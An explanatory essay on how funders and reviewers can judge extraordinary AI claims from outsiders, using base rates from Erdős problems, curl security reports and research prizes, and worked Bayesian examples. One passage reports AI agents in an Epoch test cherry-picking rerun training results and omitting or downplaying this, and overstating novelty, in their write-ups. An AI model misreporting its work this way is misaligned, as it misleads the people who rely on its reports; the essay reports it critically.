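# How funders and reviewers should evaluate extraordinary technical claims from outsider AI projects

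## What is an extraordinary claim from an outsider, and who has to judge it?

People and small companies with no track record in artificial intelligence regularly announce results that would change the field if true. Funders, conference organisers and forum moderators then have to decide how much attention the announcement deserves, usually before anyone else has checked it. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the startup OthersideAI, presented Reflection 70B as the best open-source language model in the world. Within days, outside testers scored it below the Llama model it was supposed to improve on, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024). In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, gave ChatGPT a 60-year-old problem from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the proof it returned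 held up, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Neither man had a record that would have helped a reader predict the outcome.

### Outsiders

An outsider is a person or group without the record, employer or contacts that reviewers normally rely on to vouch for work. arXiv, the server where researchers in computing, mathematics and physics post papers ahead of peer review, applies a similar test. Until January 2026, a newcomer could post with little more than an email address from a reputable institution. Since 21 January, authors who haven't posted in a section before have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field (Jones, 2026). A physicist with forty papers may therefore count as an outsider in machine learning and need to find an endorser before posting there.

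Being an outsider is also a matter of degree. Price had not attended university when Castelvecchi (2026) profiled him in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* But he did have an occasional collaborator, Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that the output was special and alerted experts. Price coauthored the paper that followed, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), with Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, and Jared Duker Lichtman, whose earlier bound the new proof beat. An amateur with the same chatbot output but no collaborator like Barreto would have been much more of an outsider.

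Shumer was not unknown either. He was a chief executive with a public following, and the co-founder of a cloud company worked late to get his model online, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024). He was an outsider only to the small group of organisations he said he had beaten, those that train the strongest models.

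### Extraordinary claims

An extraordinary claim is a reported result that informed people would have thought very unlikely before seeing the evidence. Not everyone would accept this definition. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" famous but never defined "extraordinary". Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the idea to David Hume's essay on miracles and reads Hume as calling a claim extraordinary only if a massive body of existing observations directly contradicts it. Claims that are merely new, or that contradict most experts' views, don't qualify. Deming objects to the sociologist Marcello Truzzi's looser definition, which counts anything unexpected as extraordinary, because people differ in what they expect.

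Deming is right that people misuse the slogan to dismiss new ideas. But under Hume's standard, almost no claim in AI would count as extraordinary. No large body of observations contradicts the idea that a startup could find a training trick the large laboratories missed. The only reason for doubt is that many well-funded people have already looked, which makes it, in The Decoder's words about Reflection 70B, "unlikely, but not impossible". Funders have nothing firmer than that kind of expectation to act on, so they need the looser definition. Its drawback, as Deming noted, is that what counts as extraordinary depends on whom you ask.

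Whether a claim seems extraordinary depends on what the person judging it already knows, as an argument among psychologists about honeybees shows. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* by Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues (2021), Richard Shiffrin describes his scepticism on reading that bees can do arithmetic. Jonathon Crystal answers with earlier studies in which bees tracked number, sorted face-like images and learned abstract rules. Arithmetic is a smaller step from those findings, and Shiffrin grants that the claim may look unlikely mainly to people outside the relevant fields. "Informed" therefore has to mean informed about the particular subject, so a clever generalist on a grant panel or a researcher from another area of AI doesn't automatically qualify.

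Expectations also go out of date, especially quickly in AI. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi in spring 2026 that a year earlier people had suspected language models might never get beyond their training data. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the result as the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Ten more advances followed on 1 August. The claim that a chatbot had solved an open Erdős problem would have been extraordinary in early 2025, but it was fairly common by the second half of 2026.

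How extraordinary a claimed solution is depends on the problem. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an AI agent that settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. For *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems tried them, with $300 to spend per problem. The best solved 3% and the other four solved none. A stranger's claim that month to have solved some Erdős problem was therefore ordinary, while a claim to have solved ten of Bloom's 68 would have been extraordinary.

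Two quantities help make "very unlikely" specific enough to debate. The base rate is the share of comparable past claims that turned out to be true. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false. A screenshot of a high score has a ratio not far above one, since people with false claims can produce screenshots too.

### The vocabulary of testing

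Most disputes about AI claims depend on a few technical terms, and explaining one episode from 2025 requires nearly all of them. In June of that year, Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training). Large chatbots have many billions. Wang's team reported that the model, whose design was inspired by the brain, scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only 1,000 tasks.

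ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Its tasks are small visual puzzles. Public benchmarks are vulnerable to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. The usual protection is a hidden test set, made up of tasks that the organisers keep from developers so that nobody can fit a system to them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-1, ran the model on a hidden test set and described the exercise in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

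ARC Prize also ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much of the result depends on it. It found that the performance came from an unexpected source. A later paper, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), cites two separate ablation studies as showing that the two-module design, the model's most advertised feature, was not the core of its success at solving puzzles.

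A harness is the code, prompts and tools around a model when someone tests it, and it alone can change a score substantially. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) analyzes a smaller successor to Wang's network. The harness had the model answer 1,000 variations of each puzzle and then took a vote, which added 10.75 percentage points over a single attempt. The analysis also reports a very clean ablation, in which accuracy dropped to zero when a blank or random label replaced the puzzle's identifier.

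People often confuse reproduction with replication. Reproduction means getting the reported result again from the claimant's own code, weights or data, while replication means getting it with an independent implementation or new data. Reproduction is much easier when a model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It is also the weaker check, because any mistakes in the claimant's materials carry over. Reflection 70B's announced scores came partly from a bug in the evaluation code, and an outsider who reran that code could have got the same inflated scores and accepted them.

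### Six kinds of claim

What would show a claim to be false depends on what sort of claim it is, and outsiders' announcements often run several together.

Someone who presents a new architecture or training method claims both that the system performs at a certain level and that the new idea is the reason. The first claim fails if an independent run scores much lower. The second fails if the system performs as well without the idea, or if a plain model with the same data, computing power and tuning does as well. The second claim came into question for Wang's network, and a judge who had only rerun the model would have missed the problem.

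A claim to a benchmark record is narrower. It is false if the same weights, run in the harness the claimant describes, don't reach the reported score, or if the competing models were tested under worse conditions. A score that drops sharply on hidden tasks is a slightly different failure, because the original score was real but didn't measure the ability people thought it measured.

When a project claims a cost or speed gain, reviewers should look at the baseline. "Ten times cheaper" is false if the expensive version was badly tuned, if the cheap version gives worse answers, or if the total leaves out the cost of failed runs and data preparation. A gain can also be real on a small model and vanish on a large one. Outsiders with little money will usually have tested only small models, so they can easily make this mistake honestly.

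A claim to have a working product is false if the product breaks on inputs that the visitor picks, or if a human operator or another company's model is secretly doing the work. Some users suspected that the online version of Reflection 70B was passing questions to Anthropic's Claude. The founder of the firm that supplied the model's training data and ran the online version denied it.

Even a theorem, which ought to be the easiest kind of claim to judge, can take a long time to check. One counterexample disproves the statement, and one bad step invalidates the proof (though the statement may still be true), but the bad step can be hard to find. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, told Castelvecchi that AI models can produce convincing work in which "it takes a lot of time to figure out if there is a mistake". Writing the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks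 every step, removes most of that work, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the question. Snyder, in *Star Fleet Math*, lists 27 proposed solutions to Erdős problems from an independent AI system. The first is for Problem 123, which asks about any three whole numbers from 1 upwards that share no common factors, while Snyder's Lean theorem covers only numbers above 1. The change is reasonable here, because the original statement is trivially false if all three numbers are 1. In another problem, a similar small change could remove all the difficulty.

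The last kind of claim is a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, including when nobody can check their work. These claims are the hardest to refute because they tend to be general promises about systems that don't exist yet. A reviewer can show that one is false by applying the method to a current model and finding that the model still does what the method was meant to rule out, but passing that test is only weak evidence that the method would work on a stronger model. Some proposals are essays that make no testable predictions. A sensible first step with these is to ask the claimant what result would change their mind, because if none would, there isn't yet a claim to test.

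### The judges

Forum moderators have the least time. LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts a lot of AI safety writing, has been getting about a dozen obviously machine-written posts a day, and its moderators have spent five to fifteen minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or around a minute each. The site's *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* explains that a post has to be "reliably true, with low cost to moderator attention", so being true is not enough. An updated version bars first-time writers from submitting any AI-generated text. Moderators answer to their readers, and a wrong rejection has almost no consequences for them, since the author can publish elsewhere.

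arXiv's screeners and endorsers are in a similar squeeze. The server passed 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time in March 2026, about double the 2020 figure, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. Monperrus, a researcher who publishes a procedure for strangers seeking endorsement, asks for the full draft and puts it through an automated AI review first, because reading every paper in depth takes too long.

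Conference reviewers read more closely, but they rarely rerun anyone's code. Most are unpaid volunteers with many papers to review by a deadline, and they usually work anonymously. They award places in the programme, which other people then treat as a mark of quality.

Prize organisers have the easiest job, since they can set the rules and the test in advance and then let anyone enter. In 2025 ARC Prize gave first place among its paper awards to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with just 7 million parameters. But a prize can only judge claims that fit its test, and when organisers check claims from outside their contest, publicity can influence which ones they choose. ARC Prize checked Wang's network because it was popular as well as novel, after discussion of it had drawn more than 4 million views on X. An equally good idea that few people had read about would probably have waited longer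 for a check.

Grantmakers and investors decide whether to fund a project, and both can take weeks over the decision and pay a specialist to examine the claim. Grantmakers answer to donors, trustees or a legislature, so they risk embarrassment by funding nonsense but not by declining a grant. They can limit the damage with staged funding, in which each payment depends on the result of a check. Investors answer for returns, and one large success can pay for many failures, so they can tolerate being wrong more often than grantmakers can. They can also ask for private access to a system, but what they learn seldom becomes public, so the next judge has to repeat the work.

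### Two ways to be wrong

All of these people can make the same two mistakes. They can fund, publish or endorse a false claim (a false acceptance), or they can reject a true one (a false dismissal).

False acceptances tend to come to light, because acceptance puts the thing in front of people who will use it. A downloadable model gets users, and some of them run their own tests. A false dismissal mostly removes the claim from view. The claimant gives up, or posts it somewhere nobody reads, and the test that would have embarrassed the judge never happens. It surfaces only if the claimant is stubborn or if someone else finds the same thing later, and by then few people remember who said no. Nor does anyone's job depend on it. Trustees ask about the grant that failed, and I doubt

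 many of them ask for a list of the good projects that got away.

Price's proof could easily have been overlooked in this way. Lichtman told Scientific American that ChatGPT's raw output was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to sift through it and work out what it meant. A busy reader could have stopped after two paragraphs. The problem would have stayed open, as it had for sixty years, and nobody would have counted that as an error.

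The psychologists arguing about honeybees also had the old disagreement over how much each mistake matters. Shiffrin would publish unlikely findings fairly freely and accept many false leads for the sake of a few important discoveries, arguing that researchers ignore most of the bad ones. E.-J. Wagenmakers answered that false claims accumulate, waste researchers' time and are almost impossible to dislodge once in print. Joachim Vandekerckhove made what is probably the most useful point. When a surprising paper has no published follow-up, everybody may have ignored it, or several groups may have spent months failing to replicate it and never published their results. Some false acceptances therefore stay hidden too, along with the work wasted on them.

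False dismissals are harder to count than mistaken grants. A grantmaker can review the projects it funded, but to estimate how many good ones it refused, it would have to keep the refused applications and later pay someone to test a sample.

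## How often do such claims turn out to be true?

Nobody keeps a register of the AI claims that outsiders make, so nobody knows what share of them have held up. The claims that reach the news are a poor guide. In a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said of AI's record on open problems, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom, who quote the lecture, add that this leaves a count of successes without a count of attempts. Scientific American covered Liam Price's proof, but anyone else who typed an Erdős problem into ChatGPT that spring and got nonsense had no result to announce.

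Publicity can also make outsider claims seem less reliable than they are, because a spectacular collapse like Reflection 70B is more newsworthy than a small company whose modest claim turned out to be right. A funder who relies on memory could end up too trusting or too cynical.

Complete counts exist for AI systems' attempts at Erdős problems, strangers' reports of security holes in a piece of software, and contest entries. Researchers have also retested batches of published methods. None of these is a sample of outsiders' extraordinary claims about AI, so each gives only a rough idea of how often such claims turn out to be true.

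### AI attempts at Erdős problems

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven keep a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. In early 2026 it showed a success rate of 1 to 2%, mostly on the easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The article reported that Neel Somani had used GPT-5.2 Pro to prove problem 281, a result Tao called perhaps the most unambiguous case so far. Someone who had heard only about problem 281 would have badly overestimated the success rate.

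Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* produced a more reliable figure in August by fixing the list of problems in advance and reporting every result. The best of the five systems tested, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two of Bloom's 68 problems, or 3%, with one attempt of up to 72 hours at each. This is close to the database's 1 to 2%, but partly by coincidence, because the database includes much easier problems and covers weaker models.

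The figure also depends on how much someone is willing to spend. Epoch kept running GPT-6 Astra on the same problems, less systematically and with bigger budgets, and it eventually solved five of the 68, or 7%. That took more than $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original test. Two of the five were solved in only one of three attempts. Someone who posted only the successful run would be telling the truth, but readers would not know about the two failures.

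Even the number of successes can be uncertain. The nine Erdős results in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* are formal statements that cover seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved.

All of these figures describe attempts by AI systems. A funder sees claims, and the share of claims that are true can be much higher or lower than the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose 1,000 people each give an AI system an open problem, 1.5% of the attempts work, and all 15 people with correct solutions announce them. Some of the other 985 will wrongly believe they succeeded. If one in a hundred of them announces a solution, there are about ten false announcements, and 60% of all announcements are true. If one in ten does, the true share drops to 13%, and if half do, it drops to 3%.

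How often claims turn out to be true depends at least as much on how well claimants check their work as on how good they are at solving the problem. In Epoch's test, a program accepted a solution only if Lean could verify it and the theorem exactly matched Epoch's statement. This cut false announcements to practically zero, even though 97% of the best model's attempts failed.

### The curl record

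The best record of strangers' technical claims comes from curl, a free program for moving data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Anyone can report a security hole to its maintainers, who check whether it is real, so there is a count of claims and a verdict on each. Claiming to have found a hole in 180,000 lines of code is less extraordinary than claiming to have found a new route to general intelligence. But the reporters are mostly people the maintainers have never heard of, and many of them exaggerate.

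Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, began paying for genuine reports in 2019, with rewards from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 the scheme had brought in 81 real vulnerabilities and paid out just over $90,000, and Stenberg considered it a success. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports Stenberg's estimate that about one report in six used to be real.

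Then language models made it very easy to write a convincing report. One from May 2025 described a new exploit in how curl handles HTTP/3, a recent web protocol, with a working demonstration and debugging output. The supposedly faulty function didn't exist in curl, and the debugging output was fake. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it.

According to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine by early July. About 20% were obvious AI output. The remaining three quarters were wrong or unimportant in more ordinary ways, though Stenberg suspected AI in many of those too. He also thought many senders sincerely believed they were helping.

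The 5% figure comes from a small sample. At around two reports a week, curl had received about 50 by then, so only two or three were real. A long-run rate anywhere from 1% to 15% could produce a count like that by chance. Better evidence for the drop is that it lasted, since Stenberg still put the rate at one in 20 or 30 at the start of February 2026.

Each report took up three or four of the seven people on the security team for half an hour to three hours each. If 5% of reports identify a real vulnerability, that comes to 30 to 240 hours of skilled time per real vulnerability.

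Stenberg tried several filters. A form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but a newcomer can open a new account the next week. Bans failed for the same reason. Public shaming helped a bit. Some people suggested charging a fee, refundable for good reports, but this seemed hostile to Stenberg for a project that wants to be open to everyone.

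Stenberg stopped paying for curl security reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. On 4 February he thought the early data showed little difference. By the end of the month the flood of reports had "dried out substantially", he wrote in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026), though he wondered whether people just hadn't found the new address yet. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so from 1 March the reports went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

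The bad reports didn't come back. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the confirmed rate was 15 to 16% by late April, level with 2024 or slightly better. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Almost all of them involved AI, which had made the 2025 reports much worse but was now producing good ones.

It's hard to be sure why, because the reward, the website and the quality of the AI tools all changed within a few months. The tools look like the main cause, because maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, and they can't all have cancelled a bounty that winter. Removing the reward may still have deterred some people who were submitting unchecked chatbot output.

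Whatever the cause, the rate rose three to five times in under three months. A funder who had carefully measured the base rate in January would have been badly wrong by April, and could not have predicted the change from the January data. Any base rate for AI-related claims should therefore be dated, and one from before spring 2026 probably needs to be measured again.

Invented reports have been practically gone since the spring, according to Stenberg in *ignore the slop*, but by mid-2026 the curl team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The maintainers were so worn out that they accepted no vulnerability reports in July, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in posts alongside *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

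Two later episodes show how much the rate depends on what counts as true. In May someone scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed with one after some hours of checking. In November Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and the team accepted five, or 11%, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers had recently raised the threshold for a minor vulnerability.

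In the November batch, 11% of the claims were true if judged as claims about security holes, and 91% were true if judged as claims that something was wrong with the code. A funder could face the same ambiguity when an outsider says a new training method "solves" a weakness of current models and the method does improve things slightly. It's best to write down what would count as true before estimating how often such claims are true.

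### Contests and open calls

Contest organisers know exactly how many people entered, which is useful for estimating base rates. ARC Prize (2025) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions to its contest that year. The best team scored 24% on the hidden test set, fifth place scored under 7%, and nobody won the Grand Prize. These results are better evidence of how hard the puzzles were than of how often claims turn out to be true, because most entrants weren't claiming anything beyond the score the organisers gave them.

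The contest also took papers, and there the counts are easier to misread. The organisers received 90 papers and had planned three prizes, which would have rewarded about 3% of them. They were so pleased with the standard that they added five runners-up and eight honourable mentions, which raised the share to 18% without any change to the papers. An acceptance rate depends on how many prizes or grants there are and how good the other entries were, and a rejected paper may be correct.

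OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, which paid for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, funded about 50 of roughly 2,700 applications. The rejections don't show that the other applicants' claims were false, because the budget was fixed and most applications proposed work that hadn't been done yet.

Prizes can also go to ideas that don't work. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, invited proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, meaning getting an AI system to report what it knows even when a false answer would please people more. Of the 197 proposals it received, 32 (16%) won prizes of $5,000 or more and 24 others got honourable mentions. The center rewarded interesting ideas, including some its researchers could refute with a new counterexample, and it still considered the problem unsolved afterwards.

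The Inverse Scaling Prize is more useful because researchers later retested its winning tasks. It asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and eleven tasks won prizes. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) tested all eleven on models trained with five times as much computing power. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell at first and then recovered in the largest models. The entrants had measured correctly, and the organisers had been right to accept their measurements, but for most of the tasks the decline didn't continue in larger models.

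### Retests of published improvements

Even published improvements tend to shrink when someone else tests them, though they should be more reliable than strangers' announcements because they have been reviewed and the researchers usually have a reputation to protect. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tested many published changes to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all chatbots, under the same conditions. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly minor tweaks or had been developed in the codebase the team was using, so the team suspected that many gains depend on details of the implementation.

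Optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training, did no better. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2021) compared fifteen popular optimisers in more than 50,000 training runs. The newer ones didn't consistently beat Adam, which dates from 2014.

Both studies are old by AI standards, and the newest work of this kind deals with harnesses. *Beneath the Surface* (Xiaobo Wang, Zimu Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined systems in which a harness improves automatically while the model inside it stays the same. Benchmark scores can rise this way, but the gains were unreliable and costly, and they didn't transfer consistently. Harnesses are much easier to change than architectures, so these findings support the 2021 results only loosely.

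The original numbers may still be genuine, because a change can help in one codebase, with one set of tuning choices, and do nothing elsewhere. Outsiders have usually tried a change in only one codebase, so their results will probably generalize less well.

More and more outsiders will also use AI agents to run their experiments and write their papers, which adds another problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After Epoch adjusted for its slower training and excluded the inflated part of its score, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's achieved none.

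Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good ones. Training the same network twice gives slightly different scores, so keeping only the good runs can make a useless method look useful. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as mostly new.

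*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reached a similarly poor verdict from two case studies. That is a tiny sample, and newer models will do better at the research. But a person who hands a project to an agent and reads only the final report could announce a breakthrough in good faith. In the arithmetic about Erdős attempts, such announcements increase the share of failures that people announce as successes.

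### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a reviewer takes the base rate. Suppose a stranger writes to a grantmaker about a new optimiser that halves the cost of training. The obvious class is outsider AI claims, but nobody has counted how many of those turned out to be true. Published optimisers do have a track record, and most failed to beat Adam reliably. Research written up by AI agents may also be relevant, though there are only a handful of cases and the results were poor. There are no numbers for people with successful careers in other fields, a narrower class the grantmaker might consider if the letter is full of praise from friends in finance.

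The kind of claim and the checks it passed before anyone announced it matter most in choosing a reference class. A proof that Lean has accepted belongs in a different class from one that a chatbot called correct, even if both concern the same problem. The next most important feature is how recent the cases are, for the reasons the curl team found. When two reasonable classes give different answers, evaluators should keep both and use the range.

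If a funder estimates the base rate from a narrow class, such as "claims without released code", the base rate already reflects the missing code. Treating the missing code as a warning sign later would count the same evidence twice. It's simpler to start with a broad class and consider the details of the particular claimant in the next step.

With those cautions, the records support rough ranges for three types of claim by people the judge knows nothing about.

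The first kind is a specific technical finding that an expert could check in hours or days, such as a security hole or an error in someone's evaluation code. Estimating that 3 to 17% of these are true is defensible, since that range covers curl's worst and best periods. The upper half of the range fits late 2026 better. The same range probably applies to proofs when the claimant has only a chatbot's text, though the database figure for Erdős attempts would justify a lower estimate for a famous problem.

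For a claim that a new method beats strong existing ones, a 5 to 30% chance of being true seems reasonable, if "true" means that the gain holds up when somebody else tests it. This estimate is rough. Most published improvements fail when retested, and four of the eleven prize-winning tasks held up at larger scale, so 30% is generous for work that no reviewer has seen. The larger the claimed gain, the closer to 5% a judge should start.

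The third type is a claim to have solved one of the field's central problems, such as alignment. The records contain no successes, but they can still be used to estimate an upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent tries would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. For the 197 proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, that bound is about 1.5%. The proposals weren't fully independent and many entrants would have claimed less than a full solution, so the estimate can't be much more precise than "below 2%", and the real rate could be much lower.

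A problem's fame alone shouldn't put a claim about it in that last group. The Jacobian conjecture, a question about when polynomial maps can be reversed, had attracted wrong proofs for decades, and a stranger's claim to have settled it would once have belonged there. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. Anyone with computer algebra software can check a counterexample like that, so nobody had to rely on the past failure rate for long.

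## How much evidence should an unlikely claim need?

If only one in twenty or fifty claims from strangers holds up, a judge needs evidence strong enough to pick it out. The usual maxim, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, is sound but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. A judge can work that out with Bayes' rule, given a base rate and some idea of how bad a mistake would be.

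### Hume, Laplace and Sagan

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, Hume starts his discussion of miracles from the rule that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". We trust witnesses because experience shows that people usually report things correctly. When a witness reports something that seldom or never happens, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of such events. Hume advises asking which would be more miraculous, the event or a false report of it, and rejecting the more miraculous one.

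Hume published this in 1748 without any calculation. His critic Richard Price, a philosopher and minister, supplied one. Price edited the essay on probability that Thomas Bayes left at his death in 1761, and wrote about half of the published version. Stigler (2018) argues in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* that Price did this work to refute Hume. By Bayes' method, a perfect record makes an exception very unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Price imagined a tide that had come in on schedule a million times in a row, for which the chance of failure on any given day is about as likely to be above one in 1.5 million as below it.

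Pierre-Simon Laplace showed in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that a report isn't doubtful just because the event it describes was unlikely. In his example, a witness who lies one time in ten says that ball number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbered balls. The odds against 79 were 999 to 1, but the report is 90% likely to be true, because a lying witness could have named any of 999 wrong numbers. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness reports a white ball, the report is less than 1% likely to be true, because a witness who lies about a black ball can only say it was white.

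Laplace then supposed that the witness had bet on number 79, so that one in nine of the witness's lies would name it. The probability that 79 was actually drawn falls from 90% to 7.5%. A founder who announces the top score on a leaderboard is in much the same position as the witness, because people who fake a result rarely claim a lower place.

The modern wording, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", dates from the 1970s. A message on the American Dialect Society's mailing list traces it to Carl Sagan in the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977, though Marcello Truzzi said he had adapted the phrase from Hume and Laplace. Sagan repeated it in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain* when discussing claims about levitation, alien visitors and pyramids that keep razor blades sharp.

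### Does a new idea count as extraordinary?

Deming's examples of people misusing the maxim include its use against the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid caused a sudden cooling 12,900 years ago. Supporters had found iridium, glass spherules and signs of widespread wildfire in sediment of the right age. Two critics still called the hypothesis an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, and warned that "spectacular stories" would use up scientists' credibility.

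As Deming reads Hume, a claim is extraordinary only if a mass of observations contradicts it, and those observations must also have been made under exactly the conditions the claim describes. On this view, cold fusion was not extraordinary, because earlier failures no longer count against a result if the experimenter changes even one parameter. The claim that an aeroplane could fly was not extraordinary either, because the stones people had seen falling had no engines or wings.

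Deming's definition fits what Hume called a miracle, but Hume also wanted good evidence for things that were just unfamiliar. He describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and says that the prince "reasoned justly". The reports were unlike the prince's experience but didn't contradict it, because he had never been anywhere cold. Hume adds in a footnote that such an event may be called extraordinary and "requires a pretty strong testimony".

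The one-parameter rule would also be easy to abuse. Every new optimiser differs in some detail from the fifteen that Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig compared, so by Deming's standard the disappointing results of those fifteen would be irrelevant to the next one. It's more reasonable to treat similar failures as evidence and give identical failures more weight.

Deming is more convincing in saying that science doesn't have two types of evidence. A claim with a low base rate needs more evidence, but of the same sort as any other claim. So8res points out in *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* that people can reject an ordinary claim by demanding extraordinary evidence for it. In the discussion by Shiffrin and colleagues, the psychologist Mary Murphy worries that strict criteria favour existing theories and the kinds of scientists who produced them. Outsiders have reason to worry about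 this too. A reviewer who calls a claim extraordinary should be able to name the past failures that make it so.

### Bayes' rule with numbers

In its odds form, Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98.

Suppose an unknown developer announces a training method that lets a small model match models ten times its size. A reviewer gives the claim a prior (its probability before looking at the evidence) of 2%, which is below the range for ordinary new methods because the claimed gain is so large. The rates in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for outsiders' claims.

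Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims like this one are true, and developers report a high score for 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. Then 180 true claims and 5,880 false ones have high scores, so a high score raises the probability that a claim is true from 2% to about 3%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), so the score is weak evidence.

Next, someone else runs the model on a hidden test set. If 80% of the true claims pass and 4% of the false ones do, 144 true claims and about 235 false ones remain, so the probability that a remaining claim is true is now 38%. Finally, an independent team trains the model again from scratch and gets the same result. If this happens with 80% of the remaining true claims and 10% of the remaining false ones, about 115 true and 24 false claims are left, and the probability rises to 83%.

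The hidden test was the strongest evidence, with a ratio of 20, and the result depends heavily on how often false claims pass it. If 10% of them passed instead of 4%, the 38% would fall to 20% and the final 83% to 66%.

Labels such as "strong evidence" can mislead. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023), a paper on the statistics of searching for life elsewhere, mentions a widely used scale on which a ratio of 10 counts as strong. A ratio of 10 raises a claim's probability from 2% to 17%, so the claim is still probably false. The paper also considers an experimenter with infinite prior odds, whom no amount of data could persuade. A reviewer who puts the chance of a claim at exactly zero has the same problem, and should use a very small number instead.

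### Tests that share a flaw

The ratios in the example could be multiplied because each rate applied to claims that had already passed the earlier checks. People often multiply without confirming this, and conclude that two tests with ratios of 20 have a combined ratio of 400.

Suppose half of the false claims that pass the hidden test do so because the questions have leaked. A second test that draws on the same leaked questions will pass all of those again. About 2% of false claims will then pass both tests, as will 64% of true ones if their failures are independent, for a combined ratio of about 31. This raises the probability of the developer's claim from 3% before any outside test to 49%, whereas multiplying the two tests' ratios of 20 would have given 92%.

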